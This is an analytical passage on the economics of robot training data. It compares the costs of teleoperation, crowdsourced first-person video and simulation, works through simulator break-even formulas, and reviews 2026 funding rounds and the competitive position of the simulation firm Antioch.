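Teleoperation is expensive because an hour of work yields much less than an hour of usable data. *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包* (张, 2026) reports that He He, a vice-president at JD.com's technology arm, said that a year ago an operator had to work eight hours to produce one usable hour. *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?*, from the American vendor Robotics Center, gives $25 to $50 an hour for a trained operator, who can record 30 to 60 usable demonstrations of a familiar task in that time. If each lasts 10.7 seconds, the average in a large public dataset from AgiBot, an hour of data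 takes about 336 demonstrations. An operator who records 40 an hour and earns $40 an hour would need 8.4 hours, at a cost of $336 in wages alone. New tasks cost more because 20 to 40 percent of the demonstrations fail quality checks, according to Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*.

Chinese robot operators earn 21 to 26 yuan ($3 to $4) an hour, but *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, from the investment newsletter insidecm, calculates that their employers may still be selling data below cost. A humanoid that costs 308,100 yuan and lasts three years loses 281 yuan in value a day. One busy station at AgiBot's data factory recorded about 36 minutes of data a day. At that rate, wages and the robot cost 740 to 890 yuan per usable hour, before rent, checking and labelling. Across the whole factory, output averaged under seven minutes per robot per day, which raises the cost to between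 3,990 and 4,800 yuan per usable hour.

The higher estimate is probably too high for a factory in normal operation. It is based on press reports of the factory's output in its first nine months, and on the assumption that 100 robots were there throughout. It also implies about 70 to 85 hours of work per usable hour, far more than He's figure of eight. But even the lower estimate leaves little profit at the going rate.

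Egocentric video needs no robot, so wages and processing are most of the cost. One woman in China earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour filming her chores, according to Scroll.in. That is at the bottom of the range estimated earlier for Figure's contributors. A February job advertisement, Claru's *Egocentric Video Capture Specialist* (2026), appears to offer $40 to $45 an hour. Advertised pay can be misleading. Mifeng, a data company that AgiBot spun out in February, advertised 45 yuan an hour for its filming app, but a reporter for 虎嗅 found a base rate of 20 yuan, with bonuses for long days. The reporter filmed for half an hour, had just over 20 minutes accepted, and earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera cost at least 19 yuan a day.

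Turning the footage into training data can cost more than filming it. An unnamed expert put filming at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), citing the newsletter ChinaTalk. That is more than the selling price 虎嗅 found. The expert may have had made-to-order footage in mind, for which the seller must also reconstruct each hand's exact movements.

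The price of an hour of simulation depends on how much experience a GPU can generate, which varies widely. Robotics Center puts the rental price of one GPU at $2 to $3 an hour, so a warehouse scene with several realistic cameras would cost that much per simulated hour if it ran at real speed on one GPU. Simulated walking robots without cameras are much simpler, and if 4,000 of them shared the same GPU, an hour of walking would cost less than a tenth of a cent per robot. GraspVLA's billion training images took 160 GPUs ten days, which would cost $77,000 to $115,000 at these rates, or about a hundredth of a cent per image. RoboWorld's comparison of eight policies took 100 hours on one GPU, which would cost $200 to $300.

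These costs are low even after allowing for simulated data being less useful. *Genie Sim 3.0* puts the rate at about two simulated demonstrations to one real one, so replacing an hour of teleoperation would take $4 to $6 of computing. At ten to one, the least favourable estimate from the co-training experiments, it would take $20 to $30, still well below the Chinese price for teleoperation. These figures exclude the cost of building and calibrating the simulator, and Antioch's own charges.

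### When a simulator pays for itself

If a company spends F on building and calibrating a simulator, and each test costs r on a real robot and s in simulation, the simulator has paid for itself after

n = F / (r − s)

tests. Suppose the company building the warehouse robot spends $200,000 on its simulator, a real test costs $50 and a simulated one costs $0.50. (These numbers are invented.) Each simulated test saves $49.50, so the company breaks even after about 4,040 tests.

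This assumes that the company calibrates the simulator once. If each recalibration costs C and the company needs one every k tests, the average saving per test falls by C/k, and the break-even point becomes

n = F / (r − s − C/k)

With recalibrations at $20,000 each, the result depends heavily on how often the company needs them.

| Tests between recalibrations | Average saving per test | Break-even point |
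|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | $49.50 | 4,040 tests |
| 2,000 | $39.50 | 5,060 tests |
| 1,000 | $29.50 | 6,780 tests |
| 500 | $9.50 | 21,050 tests |
| 400 | −$0.50 | Never |

If the company runs fewer than about 404 tests per recalibration, it loses money on every test, no matter how many it runs in total. A robot maker that replaces its gripper every few months could easily be in this position.

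The formula also overstates the value of simulation by counting every simulated test as a replacement for a real one. If the correlation between real and simulated results is 0.7, a company that wants an estimate as precise as 1,000 real tests would give still needs about 535 real tests, even with 10,000 extra simulations and the control variates method. Avoiding 465 real tests saves $23,250, but the simulations cost about $5,270, leaving a net saving of roughly $18,000. The company would have to repeat this 11 times to recover its $200,000, even without recalibrating.

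On the other hand, companies often simulate tests that they would never have run on a real robot. In this example, 30,000 tests would cost $215,000 in simulation, including the simulator, and $1.5 million on real robots. No company with a small budget would have spent the $1.5 million, so the difference isn't money saved. The company gets a list of possible faults for its $215,000, and the list could be worth the price if one of those faults would have led to a recall.

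Frequent changes of task are harder to overcome. Suppose each new product costs $30,000 to model and calibrate, and needs 500 tests. Real testing would cost $25,000 and simulation $30,250, so the company would lose $5,250 on every product by simulating and never recover its original $200,000. Simulation would be cheaper only if each product needed at least 607 tests.

Sunrise's customers make many products in small batches. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the savings from a robot can disappear if every new order needs outside engineers. Sunrise tries to limit the cost of switching products by reusing the same arms, sensors and control software, so that a new product may need only a new gripper or fixture. Its profits will also depend on how much of the simulation it can reuse.

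The same formula works for training data if r is the cost of a real demonstration. If an operator costs $40 an hour and records 40 demonstrations of a familiar task in that time, each one costs about $1 in labour. A $200,000 simulator would then have to replace 200,000 real demonstrations to pay for itself, even if simulated ones were free. If the robot and quality checks raised the cost of a real demonstration to $3, the simulator would have to replace about 67,000. MolmoBot's 1.7 million demonstrations far exceed both numbers, but most of the co-training experiments used no more than a few hundred real demonstrations per task. For a single simple task, hiring an operator is usually cheaper. Simulation is more likely to pay for itself when a robot has to work in hundreds of different places.

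A supplier like Antioch can improve these numbers by spreading fixed costs across its customers. Nebius says Antioch maintains libraries of sensor and hardware models, so two drone makers that use the same camera don't each have to pay to model it, though each still has to pay to calibrate its own drones. Antioch's value to a customer therefore depends largely on how much of F it can reuse, a figure Antioch has not published.

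### The companies that sell human video

A robot maker that can't afford its own version of Index can now buy human video from others. Maxinsights, a start-up in Santa Clara, California, has more than 5,000 contractors in six countries who wear cameras while they work, according to *Maxinsights raises $30M to turn everyday chores into robot training data* (Dina, 2026). The company has recorded more than 2 million hours, of which 1.5 million are ready for training, and supplied all 200,000 hours of first-person data used for a model from the robotics company Genesis AI. It is also developing a glove that measures grip force, which Brooks complained was missing from video.

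Microagi, based in Munich, pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working, according to Stanciuc's *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (2026). Its main business is adapting existing robot models to a particular job in a customer's factory, using recordings of the workers there. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that Memories.ai, founded by former Meta researchers, hires gig workers with cameras and that its customers include three leading AI laboratories. JD.com plans to collect 5 million hours of human video within a year, with help from more than 100,000 of its employees, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*.

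At current prices, a useful amount of this data costs far less than a billion dollars. NVIDIA trained its GR00T 2 robot model on more than 400,000 hours of egocentric video, along with teleoperation and other recordings. At the Chinese rates, that much video would cost $6 million to $18 million. As NVIDIA increased the video from none to the full amount, the robots' average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent, 虎嗅 reported. The EgoScale paper used only 20,854 hours, according to EconoTimes, which would cost less than $1 million at the same rates. Its final system's success rate was 54 percent higher than that of a version without pretraining, although the final system was also trained on matched demonstrations by people and robots.

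Companies that can't copy Figure therefore have an alternative to simulation. Yao Maoqing, Mifeng's chief executive, expects real-world data to become cheaper than simulated data as recording equipment prices fall. Yao told 张 that the industry could gradually rely less on simulation once it has more than 10 million hours of data recorded without robots. Mifeng sells both the equipment and the data, so it would benefit if customers believed this. An hour of rented GPU time still costs less than an hour of finished video, but Yao could be right about scenes that take engineers weeks to build in simulation. Yao also expects that human video won't be able to replace robot recordings in later stages of training.

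Selling human video may not be a good business, though. A manager at one data company told 虎嗅 that it takes a lot of labour, is easy to enter and offers little protection from competitors. Customers can reject footage after the seller has paid for filming and processing, and EconoTimes reports that exclusive contracts may prevent the seller from offering made-to-order recordings to anyone else. In 雷峰网's *对话 EgoScale 创始人*, the founder of one such company said that no more than five of these companies would make money, including his own. Robot makers find the quality of purchased data inconsistent, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026).

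### What the funding rounds show

Investors have put similar amounts into simulation and real-world data this year.

| Company | Raised in 2026 round | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Antioch | $32 million | Software for testing in simulation |
| Machenta | $40 million | Robot model trained in simulation |
| Sunrise | $40 million, including debt | Factory robots trained in simulation |
| Maxinsights | $30 million | Human video |
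| Microagi | $55 million | Human recordings and factory deployment |
| Mecka | $60 million | Real-world data |

The three simulation companies raised $112 million and the three data companies $145 million. These are only a few rounds, so the difference doesn't show that investors prefer real data. Together, the six raised about a quarter of what Figure plans to spend on data and compute in a year, and less than 3 percent of the $10 billion that the Miami Herald says investors have put into robotics in 2026. Andreessen Horowitz alone raised a $1.1 billion fund in August for AI in the physical world, according to The Next Web.

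These investors evidently expect robot makers to buy data and tools from specialists instead of producing everything themselves. The Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities forecasts that the market for collecting robot data will grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174.1 billion in 2030. But that forecast depends on demand growing enormously while prices keep falling, and 虎嗅 notes that nobody has authoritative figures even for current sales of egocentric data.

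A funding round isn't evidence that a method works, because venture capital investors can make money on methods that usually fail. Suppose an investor thinks a start-up has a one in ten chance of returning 30 times the investment and will otherwise be worth nothing. The investor expects to triple the money on average, while believing the start-up will probably fail. Investors may see private test results, but outsiders can't tell how much those influenced the decision.

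Several of these companies were at an early stage when they raised the money. Machenta had 11 employees and would not disclose its valuation, according to Dina's *Machenta raises $40M to teach robots a task from a single demonstration* (2026). Microagi was about ten months old, with five companies collecting data and one preparing to put robots in a factory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microagi nabs $55M to teach factory robots how to work* (2026). Maxinsights has more than 30 customers, eight of them on recurring contracts, so there is demand for its data, but that doesn't show that the data makes the customers' robots reliable. Oregon State University roboticist Alan Fern called the approach "very unproven" in an interview republished by Scroll.in.

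Sunrise's debt could be more informative, because lenders don't earn more when a company does very well and care mainly about whether it can repay them. But Sunrise didn't disclose how much of its $40 million was debt or what secured it, and a lender that could seize the robots if Sunrise defaulted would worry less about how well they work.

### Antioch's suppliers and competitors

Antioch relies on larger companies for important parts of its service. The Next Web reports that Antioch's platform integrates with NVIDIA's Omniverse libraries and its robotics tools, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab. Nebius says that teams already using the Isaac tools can start using Antioch in minutes. This makes it easier for Antioch to win customers, but it should also make it easier for them to leave, since they could keep using NVIDIA's tools and do the calibration themselves. NVIDIA makes most of its money from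 chips, so it can afford to give away software that encourages people to buy them. If NVIDIA added good automatic calibration to Isaac, Antioch would be competing with one of its suppliers.

Antioch depends less on Nebius. It has already switched cloud providers once, when it moved to Nebius, and the two companies planned that move within a week. Nebius says the move cut Antioch's total cost of ownership by 23 percent and lowered the rates Antioch's customers pay. These are a supplier's marketing claims, and Nebius doesn't give actual prices. Nebius also offers an open-source framework, Physical AI Workbench, which connects tools for preparing data, generating scenes, simulating robots and training policies. Antioch fits into that framework now, but another simulator could replace it.

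Many large companies have their own simulators. Google DeepMind tests robot policies in Veo, AgiBot has Genie Sim, and World Labs bought SceniX. Smaller companies can use free software such as MuJoCo or Ai2's collection of simulated scenes. Antioch therefore has to convince customers that its calibration is better than their own engineers could achieve with these tools, and publishing error figures would help.

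### Two named customers

Ring's decision to buy from Antioch is encouraging because its parent company, Amazon, has a cloud business and many robotics engineers, and could presumably have built a simulator itself. But Ring's interest in cameras doesn't mean that Amazon's warehouse robots will use Antioch. Launchpad, the other named customer, is closer to the factory market that Antioch wants. Nebius lists seven industries that Antioch serves, including medicine and defence, but the two named customers cover only security and manufacturing.

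Antioch has not disclosed its revenue or how much of it comes from Ring. If Ring provides most of it, losing that contract would be serious. The Next Web wrote in September that the next test was whether customers beyond Ring and Launchpad would move more of their testing into simulation. Public reports since then seem to have added no named customers, accuracy figures or independent criticism of the product.

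Calibration could also limit Antioch's profits. If its engineers have to do much of it by hand for every new machine, its costs will rise almost as fast as its sales, as they do at a consulting firm. Antioch is trying to automate this work with AI agents. If that succeeds, recalibration will also become cheaper for customers, and more of them will reach the break-even point.

Falling prices for human video threaten Antioch less than they threaten a company like Machenta, which depends on simulated training. A robot maker could buy all its training data from Maxinsights and still need to test whether a software update makes its robot drop boxes.
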